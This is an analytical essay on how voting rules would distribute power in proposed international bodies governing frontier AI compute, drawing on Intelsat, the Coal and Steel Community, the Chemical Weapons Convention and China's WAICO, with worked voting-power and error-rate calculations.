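If the United States had 40% of the votes on a board of 20 governors, the other 19 could still buy a satellite that it opposed. Their 60% of the votes would fall short of the two thirds needed for the first route, but the second route needs only 17 governors. To stop the purchase, the United States would have to persuade three other governors to vote no.

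The agreement also gave small members power outside the board. All the governments met in one assembly and all the investors in another. Each member of an assembly had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The investors' assembly set general rules for prices and for sharing satellite capacity, and had to approve any large increase in the ceiling on total capital. An arbitration tribunal could annul a decision if the body that made it had no authority to do so. A compute authority could divide its work in the same way, with investors deciding which chips to buy and an assembly with equal votes setting the rules for using them.

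By March 1994 the American share of Intelsat had fallen to 20.2% (COMSAT, *Form 10-K*, 1994). It was still the largest of the 131 members' shares, but the 40% cap no longer limited it. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and customer contracts to a company, leaving ITSO as the remaining intergovernmental organization (ITSO, 2025).

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published its plan in January 2026 with a draft treaty in plain English. Unlike MIRI and ControlAI, it wants the new body to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It hopes a large lead over competitors would let the project slow down when the work became dangerous. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

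Members would need the project's approval for any training run outside it above 10²⁷ FLOP. The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

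Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership of the project:

| Owner | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear for countries that do not join |
| Other countries and companies, which buy shares in stages | 23% | Countries only |

A country stays in good standing if it does not attack members or train very large models without permission. Each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board. The draft does not specify how the eight smaller founders would split the 15%, so one of them could hold 1% or less and have no seat.

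Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the values it can have, deploying it, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The list leaves out changes to the 10²⁷ threshold and approval of members' own training runs, so the United States could apparently decide both by itself.

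If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67% of the vote, barely enough for a major decision. But companies cannot vote. If the count leaves out their shares, every share a company buys increases the American percentage of the vote.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
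| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except the reserved 10% | 58% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies buy it | 68% | Yes |
| The founders' equity only | 78% | Yes |

The last row would also apply at the start, before anyone had bought shares, if the reserved 10% did not vote. As a safeguard against this, Forethought's summary of the plan requires two thirds of the founding members (six of nine) to agree to any major decision, but the draft treaty text omits that requirement.

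### Votes and power

A member's percentage of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. On a board where three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two make a majority, so the member with two votes has as much influence as either of the others.

The Shapley-Shubik index, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, measures this kind of power. Suppose the members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. At some point a new member's votes will turn a losing group into a winning one, and that member is pivotal. The index is the fraction of all possible orderings in which a given member is pivotal:

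power of a member = orderings in which the member is pivotal ÷ *n*!

Here *n* is the number of members, and *n*! is the number of ways to order them. With equal votes, as on the IAEA board, every member has the same power.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of world AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Suppose these percentages are votes, and all other countries vote as one bloc with the remaining 5%. The four members can line up in 24 different orders.

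If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, the United States can make it alone. It is pivotal in every ordering, so its power is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If the threshold is 80%, the United States needs the support of any one other member. It is pivotal unless it comes first, so its power is 3/4. When it comes first, whoever comes second is pivotal, so each of the others has a power of 1/12, even though China has three times as many votes as the EU.

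| Votes needed | United States | China | EU | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 85% | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 86% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 100% | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Raising the threshold from 85% to 86% doubles China's voting power. At 85%, the United States can pass a decision without China if both the EU and the other countries support it. At 86%, those three are one vote short, so every decision needs both the United States and China, and no other vote matters. The EU could be paying 5% of the budget for no influence. Drafters would need to calculate the effect of each percentage point, because a small concession on the threshold could give another member a veto.

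The index also shows how much Forethought's missing safeguard matters. Suppose only the nine founders vote. Under the treaty text, the United States has 78% of the votes and all the power over major decisions. If six founders must also agree, the United States needs five partners, so it is pivotal only when it comes sixth or later, which happens in 4/9 of the orderings. The other eight founders share the remaining 5/9 of the power, although their votes have not changed.

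### What a cap would do

Under Intelsat's 40% cap, the United States would lose 35 votes in the four-member example. If the other three members shared those votes in proportion to their existing ones, China would gain 21, the EU seven, and the other countries together seven. The new totals would be 40 for the United States, 36 for China, and 12 for each of the remaining two members.

With a simple majority, the United States can win with any one partner and loses only if the other three unite against it, so it has half the voting power and each of the others has one-sixth. With a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs the votes of both the United States and China, and those votes are enough to pass it. The cap in effect recreates MIRI's two-country council, because the other two members cannot affect the result.

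Intelsat's actual method was to share the excess equally, which would give different totals:

| How the others share the excess | Votes (US, China, EU, others) | Power under a simple majority | Power under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 40, 36, 12, 12 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
| Equally | 40, 26⅔, 16⅔, 16⅔ | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 |

Equal sharing removes China's veto under the two-thirds rule, because the United States, the EU and the other countries have enough votes without China. The United States keeps its veto. Intelsat's second route for passing decisions removed the US veto too, but it would make no sense on a board of four, where "all but three" members means one member.

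The index treats every ordering as equally likely and so ignores alliances. If the EU and the other countries always voted together after the cap, any two of the three remaining voters could form a simple majority, and each would have 1/3 of the power. The American share of power would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the distribution of votes would not change. This supports Forethought's advice that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States.

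The index also leaves out influence that does not come from votes, such as Dutch control over chipmaking machines.

### Whose computing power would count?

A treaty that based votes on compute would have to define how to measure it, and the choice could change China's share by a factor of three. The 15% in the example comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the performance of chip clusters in each country in May 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted chips by owner and put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures capacity by electrical power and gives China about 11%.

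The results change if the example uses the October 2026 figures, with the EU still at 5% and all other countries holding the remaining 13%. At an 86% threshold, the United States needs any two partners. China's power falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and the EU's rises from 0 to 1/6 even though its share of compute is the same. At an 80% threshold, the EU loses all its power, because its 5% is no longer enough to help the United States reach the threshold. Because voting power depends so heavily on the estimates, governments would fight hard over how to make them.

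The same chips can also be credited to different countries depending on whether they are counted by location or by owner. The Emirati company G42 plans to build a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with several American companies. Counting by location would give the votes for its chips to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by owner could give many of them to the United States.

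Smuggling would also complicate weighting votes by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. If votes depended on declared chips, China would have a reason to declare smuggled ones, which would help inspectors. But China would then get votes for chips acquired in violation of American export controls, and the United States would probably refuse to accept that.

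Any count would also go out of date quickly. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, a country that had 15% of the total and added no chips for a year would end the year with about 4.5%. A yearly update like Intelsat's might therefore be too slow. More frequent updates would keep the votes accurate, but a country could then lose a veto in the middle of a negotiation.

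Weighting votes by computing power would reward states for acquiring more chips, an incentive similar to the one in Spain's proposal for IAEA seats. Weighting votes by investment avoids this if members pay in money, and it lets a country with few chips buy votes. But richer countries can buy more votes, and the system only works if the organization needs the money.

### Would weighting bring in the strongest states?

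The main argument for weighted votes is that the United States may refuse to join without them. It could develop AGI alone or leave the work to its companies, so it has little reason to accept one vote among many. Forethought expects the 52% share, along with money, talent and a secure supply of chips from other members, to make the project more attractive than going alone. Weighted votes also protect the organization's finances, because a country that provides half the budget can get its way by voting and has less need to threaten to withhold payment.

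Intelsat supports this argument to some extent. The United States started with a majority of the votes and later accepted a cap, and most of the world's countries eventually joined. America's partners had a strong bargaining position, though, because an international call needs a ground station at each end. An American AI model would not need a foreign partner in the same way. The founders in Forethought's proposal would have to rely on their role in the chip supply, which might weaken if American companies learned to make the equipment themselves.

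The timing of the next negotiation could weaken the other members' position. Forethought's draft is also an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the United States still needed them to expand the network. Once the AGI project had succeeded, the United States might need its partners much less, and it could veto any new treaty that reduced its 52% share. At Intelsat, the US share fell in line with use. Forethought's plan has no such adjustment in the meantime, so it resembles the 1964 rules more than the 1971 ones.

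Weighted votes are also less likely to attract China. Forethought would invite it to join later, but even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision alone. It would have to accept an American majority much like the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946. China's absence may be acceptable for a project meant only to stay ahead of it. But a halt depends on China, so weighted votes would work poorly there unless the threshold is high enough to give China a veto too.

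A halt would also give members little to invest in. Intelsat sold a service and, according to COMSAT, set its prices so that investors earned 16% to 18% before tax on capital that others used. An authority that kept chips idle would have costs but no customers, so its members' contributions would be closer to a tax than to an investment.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a note that its author has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe. Another note concedes that the voting shares underrepresent most of the world's population, but defends them on the grounds that they may be the best terms the United States would accept.

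## Should it take fewer votes to stop AI development than to permit it?

Weighted voting gives some states more influence than others over every decision. A treaty could instead allow a minority of states to stop AI development but require a large majority for it to continue. One writer's 2026 plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) relies on this idea.

The IOCCR would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few supervised sites and coordinate AI development there. Research above a compute threshold would be legal only at those sites. The threshold would fall as algorithms improved, so more research would have to move to the sites over time.

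### A strong executive and a minority that can stop it

Member states would appoint the IOCCR's leaders for fixed terms and give them enough independence to act quickly. A parliamentary body could dismiss them, and national authorities would monitor their work. The IOCCR could use the most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer systems and strengthening defenses. Once conditions stabilized, states would regain control of more of the chips under quotas based on population and need.

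The plan has different voting rules for punishing a state and for stopping AI development:

| Measure | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Restrict a state's access to the most advanced models, for a minor violation | The smallest share of members |
| Cut off its access to all advanced models | A larger share |
| Reduce its access to computing power in general | The largest share |
| Pause AI progress against the IOCCR's wishes | A large minority |
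| Switch off chips remotely | About 30% of members |

The plan gives no figures for the first four rows. The 30% is only an illustration, and the plan allows that the right number might be above 50%, which leaves open whether a minority could use the switch. In a body of 20 states, 30% would be six states and a majority would be eleven.

The argument for requiring few votes to stop AI development is that a coalition could otherwise protect a dangerous project by withholding its votes. The threshold also has to be high enough that a handful of states cannot abuse the power to halt development.

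The rules for punishing states and for switching off chips could conflict. Suppose the IOCCR has 20 members and needs 14 votes to reduce a state's computing power. If only eight members vote to do so, the measure fails, but six of them could still switch off that state's chips, with much the same effect. The author intends the switch for dangerous behavior, but the plan's published summary names no one to check that members use it for that purpose and includes no rule for turning the chips back on.

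### What the Coal and Steel Community's institutions could check

The IOCCR's executive follows the model of the European Coal and Steel Community. France proposed the Community in May 1950 and signed the Treaty of Paris with West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg eleven months later. The Community's institutions were working by August 1952. The IOCCR proposal cites this timetable as evidence that recent enemies can pool a strategic industry quickly.

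The Community's executive, the High Authority, had nine members. The governments chose eight, who then chose the ninth. None could take instructions from a government. Five votes were enough for a decision, which could bind coal and steel companies directly. The High Authority could also fine companies and collect a levy on their output.

The Council, with one minister from each state, had to agree before the High Authority could use some of its strongest powers. Agreement usually took four of the six votes, including France's or West Germany's, because at first only those two states had at least a fifth of the Community's production. A tie counted as agreement if both voted in favor and the High Authority stood by its proposal. France and West Germany could therefore block a proposal together, and either could block it with two smaller states. If both supported it, the four smaller states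 could block it only by all voting against it.

The Assembly consisted of 78 members of the national parliaments. When it debated the High Authority's annual report, it could force all nine of the Authority's members to resign by passing a motion of censure, which required two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of the whole Assembly. It never did. It could not reverse a particular decision or remove an individual member. A separate court could annul decisions that went beyond the High Authority's powers.

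The IOCCR proposal compares the members' power to halt AI progress with the Council's hold over the High Authority in the European Coal and Steel Community. In both cases governments can restrain a strong executive, but the Community's rules favored production. In a serious glut, the High Authority could limit how much coal or steel companies produced, but only with the Council's agreement. In May 1959, with unsold coal piling up, it asked for that agreement and the Council refused. If limits had been in force, a single government could have proposed ending them, and they would have ended unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. Under the same rules, restricting AI training would be harder than letting it resume.

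### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for making caution the default, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the OPCW council's 41 members vote to stop it.

Suppose the accuser and the accused both have seats on the council. Neither may vote, which leaves 39 members. If 12 support the inspection, 20 oppose it and seven abstain, it goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes. Under the council's usual rule for matters of substance, the inspection would need 28 votes in favor and would fail. Because inspections go ahead unless enough members vote against them, any nine of the 39 can keep one from being blocked, even if they only abstain or miss the meeting.

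A vote on Syria shows how much the default matters. In July 2020, after investigators blamed Syrian government forces for chemical attacks in March 2017, the council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. The vote was 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. That was one vote more than the decision needed, but two fewer than the council would have needed to stop a challenge inspection.

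However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after an attack in Douma. Governments have reason to hesitate because a request may reveal what their spies know, an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. They can also take milder steps under the convention, such as asking the council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if doubts remain after 60 days, requesting a special session of the plenary.

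The IOCCR's members might hesitate for similar reasons. Six states out of 20 might privately consider an American project dangerous but not want to be on record as having switched it off.

A mistaken shutdown could also do much more damage than a mistaken inspection. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the parties agree to extend it, and the council can consider making an accuser who abused the procedure pay some of the cost. Switching off a large data center could interrupt months of training and any services that businesses and hospitals run on the same chips. The case for letting a minority stop AI development therefore depends on how often the minority would be wrong and how much damage its mistakes would do.

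### How the threshold changes the errors

Suppose five members vote on whether to permit a training run. Each judges correctly with probability 0.8, whether the run is dangerous or safe, and their errors are independent. Each member therefore approves a dangerous run with probability 0.2. If permission takes three votes, the chance that a dangerous run gets it is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals:

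10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The last two columns of the table apply the error rates to 1,000 proposed runs, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Approvals needed | Members who can stop a run | Dangerous runs permitted | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs permitted, out of 100 | Safe runs blocked, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any three | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8 | 52 |
| 4 | Any two | 0.7% | 26% | 0.7 | 236 |
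| 5 | Any one | 0.03% | 67% | 0.03 | 605 |

Requiring a fourth approval stops about five more dangerous runs and blocks 184 more safe ones, or 36 safe runs for each dangerous one. Requiring a fifth blocks 576 safe runs for each additional dangerous run it stops. Someone who thinks a dangerous run could cause human extinction might accept even that ratio. If the worst likely outcome were a repairable accident, 36 might already be too many.

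The tradeoff also depends on how common dangerous runs are. If half of all proposed runs were dangerous, requiring a fourth approval would block four safe runs for each additional dangerous one it stopped, and requiring a fifth would block 64. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for a small class of very risky projects than for every run above a low compute threshold.

MIRI's draft requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve a run. On the same assumptions, this rule would permit 4% of dangerous runs and block 36% of safe ones. Requiring four approvals out of five would lower both figures.

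Better judgment helps more than a stricter voting rule. If each member were right 90% of the time, a simple majority would permit only 0.9% of dangerous runs and block 0.9% of safe ones. Requiring four approvals from members who are right 80% of the time would stop slightly more dangerous runs but block far more safe ones. Money spent on testing models might therefore achieve more than a long negotiation over the voting rule.

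The IOCCR's 30% switch would lead to fewer mistakes as the organization grew, if members' errors were independent. With ten members, any three could stop a project, and they would wrongly stop a safe one 32% of the time. With 20 members the figure falls to 20%, and with 50 it falls to 6%. At all three sizes, members would almost never fail to stop a dangerous project. But growth reduces mistakes only because each member is assumed to wrongly object to a safe project 20% of the time, below the 30% threshold. If members wrongly objected 35% of the time, a larger organization would stop safe projects more often than a smaller one.

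### When members make the same mistake

The assumption that the members err independently is probably the least realistic, because they may all rely on the same tests, which the laboratory itself may have run. Suppose that for half of the proposed runs, all five members follow a single test report that is right 80% of the time, and for the other half they judge independently as before.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous runs permitted | Safe runs blocked |
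|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 23% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 44% |

Most of the benefit of a stricter rule has disappeared. Unanimity still permits one dangerous run in ten, because all members can believe the same misleading report, and it blocks more than three times as many safe runs as a simple majority does. If members always followed a shared report, every rule would permit the same 20% of dangerous runs and block the same 20% of safe ones.

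The extra votes would be more useful if the voters had separate sources of evidence. *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Audits would cover the models and the developer's information security and management. If several institutes ran their own tests, a flaw in one test would be less likely to mislead them all. Reviewing the same file separately would help much less.

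### Voting from interest

Members may also vote against a run they know is safe, because a rival's company is training the model. Suppose one of the five members always votes no and the other four judge as before. If permission requires three approvals, the body blocks 18% of safe runs. If it requires four, the body blocks 59%, and if it requires all five, that one member blocks every run.

The opposite bias is more dangerous. If one member always votes yes because the run belongs to its own company, a three-vote rule permits 18% of dangerous runs, about three times as many as before. A four-vote rule permits 2.7%. This is a good reason to require more than a simple majority when members' companies stand to gain. A more direct solution would be to bar states from voting on their own companies' runs, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections. But that state's allies and customers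 could still vote, and they may share its interest.

A group that can stop a project can also demand something in return for letting it continue. In the IOCCR, the obvious thing to demand would be computing power, because the body would also distribute it. Six members of a 20-member body could threaten to switch off a valuable project unless they received larger quotas of chips, even if they did not believe the project was dangerous.

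This kind of bargaining is harder under the 30% rule than under unanimity. If eight of the 20 members threatened a shutdown, the project's supporters would need to win over only three of them to leave the group short of the six votes needed. Knowing this, some of the eight might settle for small concessions before the others did. Under unanimity, the supporters would have to satisfy every member that objected.

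Most international organizations moved away from unanimity long ago. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, early organizations required it because people believed imposing a decision on a state violated its sovereignty. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to use majority votes because unanimity was impractical. Letting a minority stop AI development would bring back some of that impracticality, but only for decisions about whether to permit development.

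### Limits on the power to stop

One way drafters could make a minority's power harder to abuse is to require a concurrent majority, which Forethought describes as a special majority that a decision must win in more than one bloc. For a shutdown, a smaller share of each bloc might be enough. If the 20 members were ten American allies and ten other states, and a shutdown needed three votes from each group, six American allies could no longer shut down a Chinese project by themselves. But a united bloc could protect its own dangerous project by withholding its votes, which the low threshold was supposed to prevent.

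The rules could also make a shutdown apply to every member's comparable projects. States could then not stop a competitor while their own laboratories kept working. This suits a danger that many projects share, such as one created by a new training method. It makes less sense when inspectors find a fault in one model, because members would have to stop a lot of safe work to deal with it, and some would vote against the shutdown for that reason.

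A minority could also be allowed to order only a temporary stop. On the five-member body, two votes might halt a run for 30 days, after which it would resume unless three members voted to keep it stopped. A mistaken or hostile minority could then delay a project by a month but not end it, provided that the same members could not immediately order another stop. But the final decision would return to a simple majority, so if members learned nothing during the 30 days and voted as before, 5.8% of dangerous runs would still go ahead. The rule would therefore need to give inspectors immediate access to the model and require the laboratory to keep it available for testing during the stop.

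## Who would represent states that have no frontier AI industry?

A power to stop AI development protects only the states that can vote to use it. Kenya and Peru train no frontier models (the most capable of their day) and own few of the chips used to train them. They would still suffer if a dangerous system escaped human control, and a ban would have to cover their territory too, because companies could otherwise move chips there.

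A body run by the leading states can act, since its members control the chips and the companies. But other governments may see little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. A body of all states would have wider consent, but the leading states might stay out, which would leave it with little to regulate. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for wide membership, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

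MIRI's two-member council is the extreme case of rule by the leaders. Four other proposals offer the remaining states more:

- *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank
- a constituent assembly promoted by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an advocacy group
- the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues drafted for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit
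- an Oxford-led blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for middle powers to build advanced AI together

| Proposal | Which states take part | Votes | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | All signatories attend a conference; the council's members are not specified | Not given | A council, with scientific and technical advice |
| Constituent assembly | Any state that joins | Weighted at first by population and GDP | The assembly, then the organization it creates |
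| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Any party, but the US and China must join | Not given | National AI safety institutes |
| Middle-power blueprint | States with substantial AI capabilities of their own | Not given | Appointed leaders, overseen by member states |

### The framework convention's five organs

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that states first sign a broad convention on principles, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems. They want an early protocol on safety, with a council to make the political decisions. An agency would write standards, accredit national licensing bodies and check compliance. Only a joint laboratory could train the riskiest permitted models, and each project would need the agency's recommendation and the council's approval. An adjudicator would hear disputes and recommend penalties to the council.

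The fifth organ, a scientific commission, would estimate how dangerous each kind of model is. The council would decide how much risk to tolerate at each of four levels, from models that need no common rules to models that nobody may build. When scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range.

Suppose the council banned any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the commission's estimates for a model ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, nobody could build it, even if most of the scientists put the risk below the limit. A country without an AI industry might therefore gain more from having one respected scientist on the commission than from a vote on the council. But someone would have to decide which estimates were reasonable, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't specify who would appoint the commissioners.

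The proposal calls for a "globally representative process" for every decision about global risks, yet it would let a core group of states adopt the safety protocol first. The council could also amend the protocol. States that joined later might find that the core group had already set the risk levels and that their seats in the general conference gave them no vote on changing those levels.

Other protocols would give poorer states better access to AI and a share of the income from it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to honor promises of redistribution if they make them before the gains arrive. Negotiating safety first could delay those promises. States could also sign each protocol separately, so the United States could join the one on safety and ignore the one on sharing income. Poorer states could refuse to sign either until both were ready, but that would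 delay the safety rules. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments could negotiate several protocols in parallel.

### An assembly weighted by population and wealth

Rufo Guerreschi, the Coalition's president, earlier led the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which was modeled on the Annapolis Convention of 1786. At that convention, delegates from five American states called for the larger one that wrote the US Constitution. The initiative aimed to get a few diverse states to start a similar process for AI. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention lead to the governance we need for AI?* suggests that seven would be enough. They would attract dozens more, then hold an assembly to write the charter of an organization that would build safe AI and ban unsafe AI.

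*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes initially weighting assembly votes by population and GDP, because states differ so much in power and three billion people are illiterate or lack internet access. The table uses approximate 2025 figures to show what this could mean if every country joined and the two measures counted equally.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | India | Nigeria | Netherlands |
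|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| GDP | 26% | 17% | 4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Half population, half GDP | 15% | 17% | 11% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The combined formula gives the United States a far larger share of the votes than equal voting would, but much less than the 75% it might have if votes were proportional to computing power. The United States and China together would have about 32%, just too little to block a decision if decisions needed two thirds of the votes. Nigeria would have twice the Netherlands' votes, despite Dutch control over chipmaking machines.

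The charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states ratified it. This rule counts states equally, so if 60 states took part, the 39 smallest could bring it into force. The US Constitution, which nine of the thirteen states had to ratify, is of limited help as a precedent because it bound only the states that ratified it. If the states with the chips stayed out of the charter, a ban on dangerous AI would achieve little.

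In a submission to the Future of Life Institute, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative offered all states membership on equal terms but was ready to give AI superpowers "substantial more voting weight". The first seven states to join would agree on the assembly's initial rules and receive temporary political and economic advantages. This would reward small countries for joining early, but later members might resent rules written by seven governments as much as rules written by two.

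The initiative also planned a joint laboratory that would cost at least $15 billion. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium that member states would manage democratically, with non-voting shares to limit the influence of private investors. The paper doesn't specify how the states would divide the votes.

*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* argues for an assembly on the grounds that states would refuse such strict bans and inspections unless they had helped to write them. More recently, the Coalition has worked toward a treaty led by the United States and China. Guerreschi now concentrates on people who might influence President Trump's AI policy, such as Vice President JD Vance and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The change suggests that even strong supporters of a broad assembly doubt it could start without those two countries. This is weak evidence, though, because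 the Coalition had raised about $70,000 in total and could hardly have organized a world assembly anyway.

### When safety institutes disagree about a pause

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, national AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and test models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause the project. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain how the institutes would reach a joint decision.

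Suppose the American institute clears an OpenAI model, while the British and Japanese institutes consider it too dangerous to develop further. Under one provision of the treaty, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. A strict reading of this would stop the project, because two institutes are not convinced. The next provision requires a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. A divided network has arguably not determined anything, so the project would continue.

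Drafters could let any single institute order a pause, but a government could then use its institute to hold up a foreign competitor. If the institutes voted instead, drafters would need to decide which ones get a vote. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had safety institutes or similar bodies. If each had one vote, France would in effect vote twice, through its own institute and the EU's, and Africa and South America would have no vote. China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work.

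The treaty could instead leave the decision to the institute in the developer's own country. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may partly happen anyway, because only the home institute may have the security clearance and access needed for the most intrusive tests. Other institutes would then have to recognize its results. In the example, Britain and Japan would judge the OpenAI model largely from an American report, and states without an institute would depend on it even more. The same research recommends regional institutes for countries that cannot afford their own. These would give them some expertise, but a dozen countries sharing one institute would need another voting rule to decide its position.

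Even a unanimous network could not stop a project by itself. The treaty makes governments responsible for enforcing a pause, so the US government would have to act against OpenAI. A temporary stop at the request of any two institutes would give the institutes time to test the model together, but would not settle a lasting disagreement.

### Middle powers as joint owners

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers" to build their own advanced AI. These are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power that are too small to keep up with the United States or China alone. Their influence would come from owning a laboratory rather than from voting on one owned by others.

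The partnership would have a few main sites, fewer than the number of member states. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their access to the resulting models might depend on how much they gave. To avoid slow negotiations, appointed leaders would run it day to day under the member states' oversight. The founders would decide whether to license the models, give members access to a central service or release them openly. They would also have to choose a voting rule, which could weight votes by contribution, as at Intelsat, or give each member one vote.

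This plan would help Canada or South Korea much more than Lesotho, which has little to contribute. Poorer countries might join as research partners, but the blueprint doesn't guarantee partners a vote. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of owners with different interests would find it harder than a single country to withhold a technology from everyone else. That could benefit outsiders, but they would have no way to object if the owners did agree to withhold it.

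The partnership would also start far behind. In October 2025, the six G7 countries other than the United States had large chip clusters equivalent to 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States, according to the data Abecassis and colleagues use. They think better methods could make up for some of the gap. But the partnership would still rely mostly on American-designed chips, so it would reduce but not end its members' dependence on the United States.

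A successful partnership would have more influence over a future compute authority, because its members could offer to limit their own models in return for limits on others. It would also add another advanced developer for the authority to restrain.

### China's new organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China first proposed in 2025, has a voting rule but is not a compute authority. Its functions are to help countries develop AI skills, match suppliers with users, coordinate standards and strategies, and promote scientific cooperation. They do not include owning, licensing or inspecting chips, and the founding agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI.

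Representatives of 29 countries signed that agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, listed 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and 13 African states, but not the United States, India, Japan or any EU country. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had become the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

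All members can take part in the agreement's Council, according to an article-by-article description by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council meets in plenary at least once a year and elects a chair with geographical balance in mind. A Secretariat carries out its decisions. Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications.

Two thirds of all members must attend for the Council to act. It first seeks consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Under the agreement, no member has a veto, and each has one vote regardless of its money or chips. Contributions will follow a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, so China will presumably pay more than Laos for the same vote.

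| Members | Needed to attend | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives 13 as the smallest number of votes that could pass a decision among the 29 original signatories, but two thirds of 20 rounds up to 14. He also warns that with only three members, a single vote could decide a question. That could happen if two members attended and one abstained.

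The voting rule would matter more if WAICO began to set binding standards, which Magliveras considers possible. Eighteen of the 38 members could adopt a standard over the objections of eight if the other 12 stayed away. But WAICO is evidence only that China will accept an equal vote in a body that has no power over its data centers.

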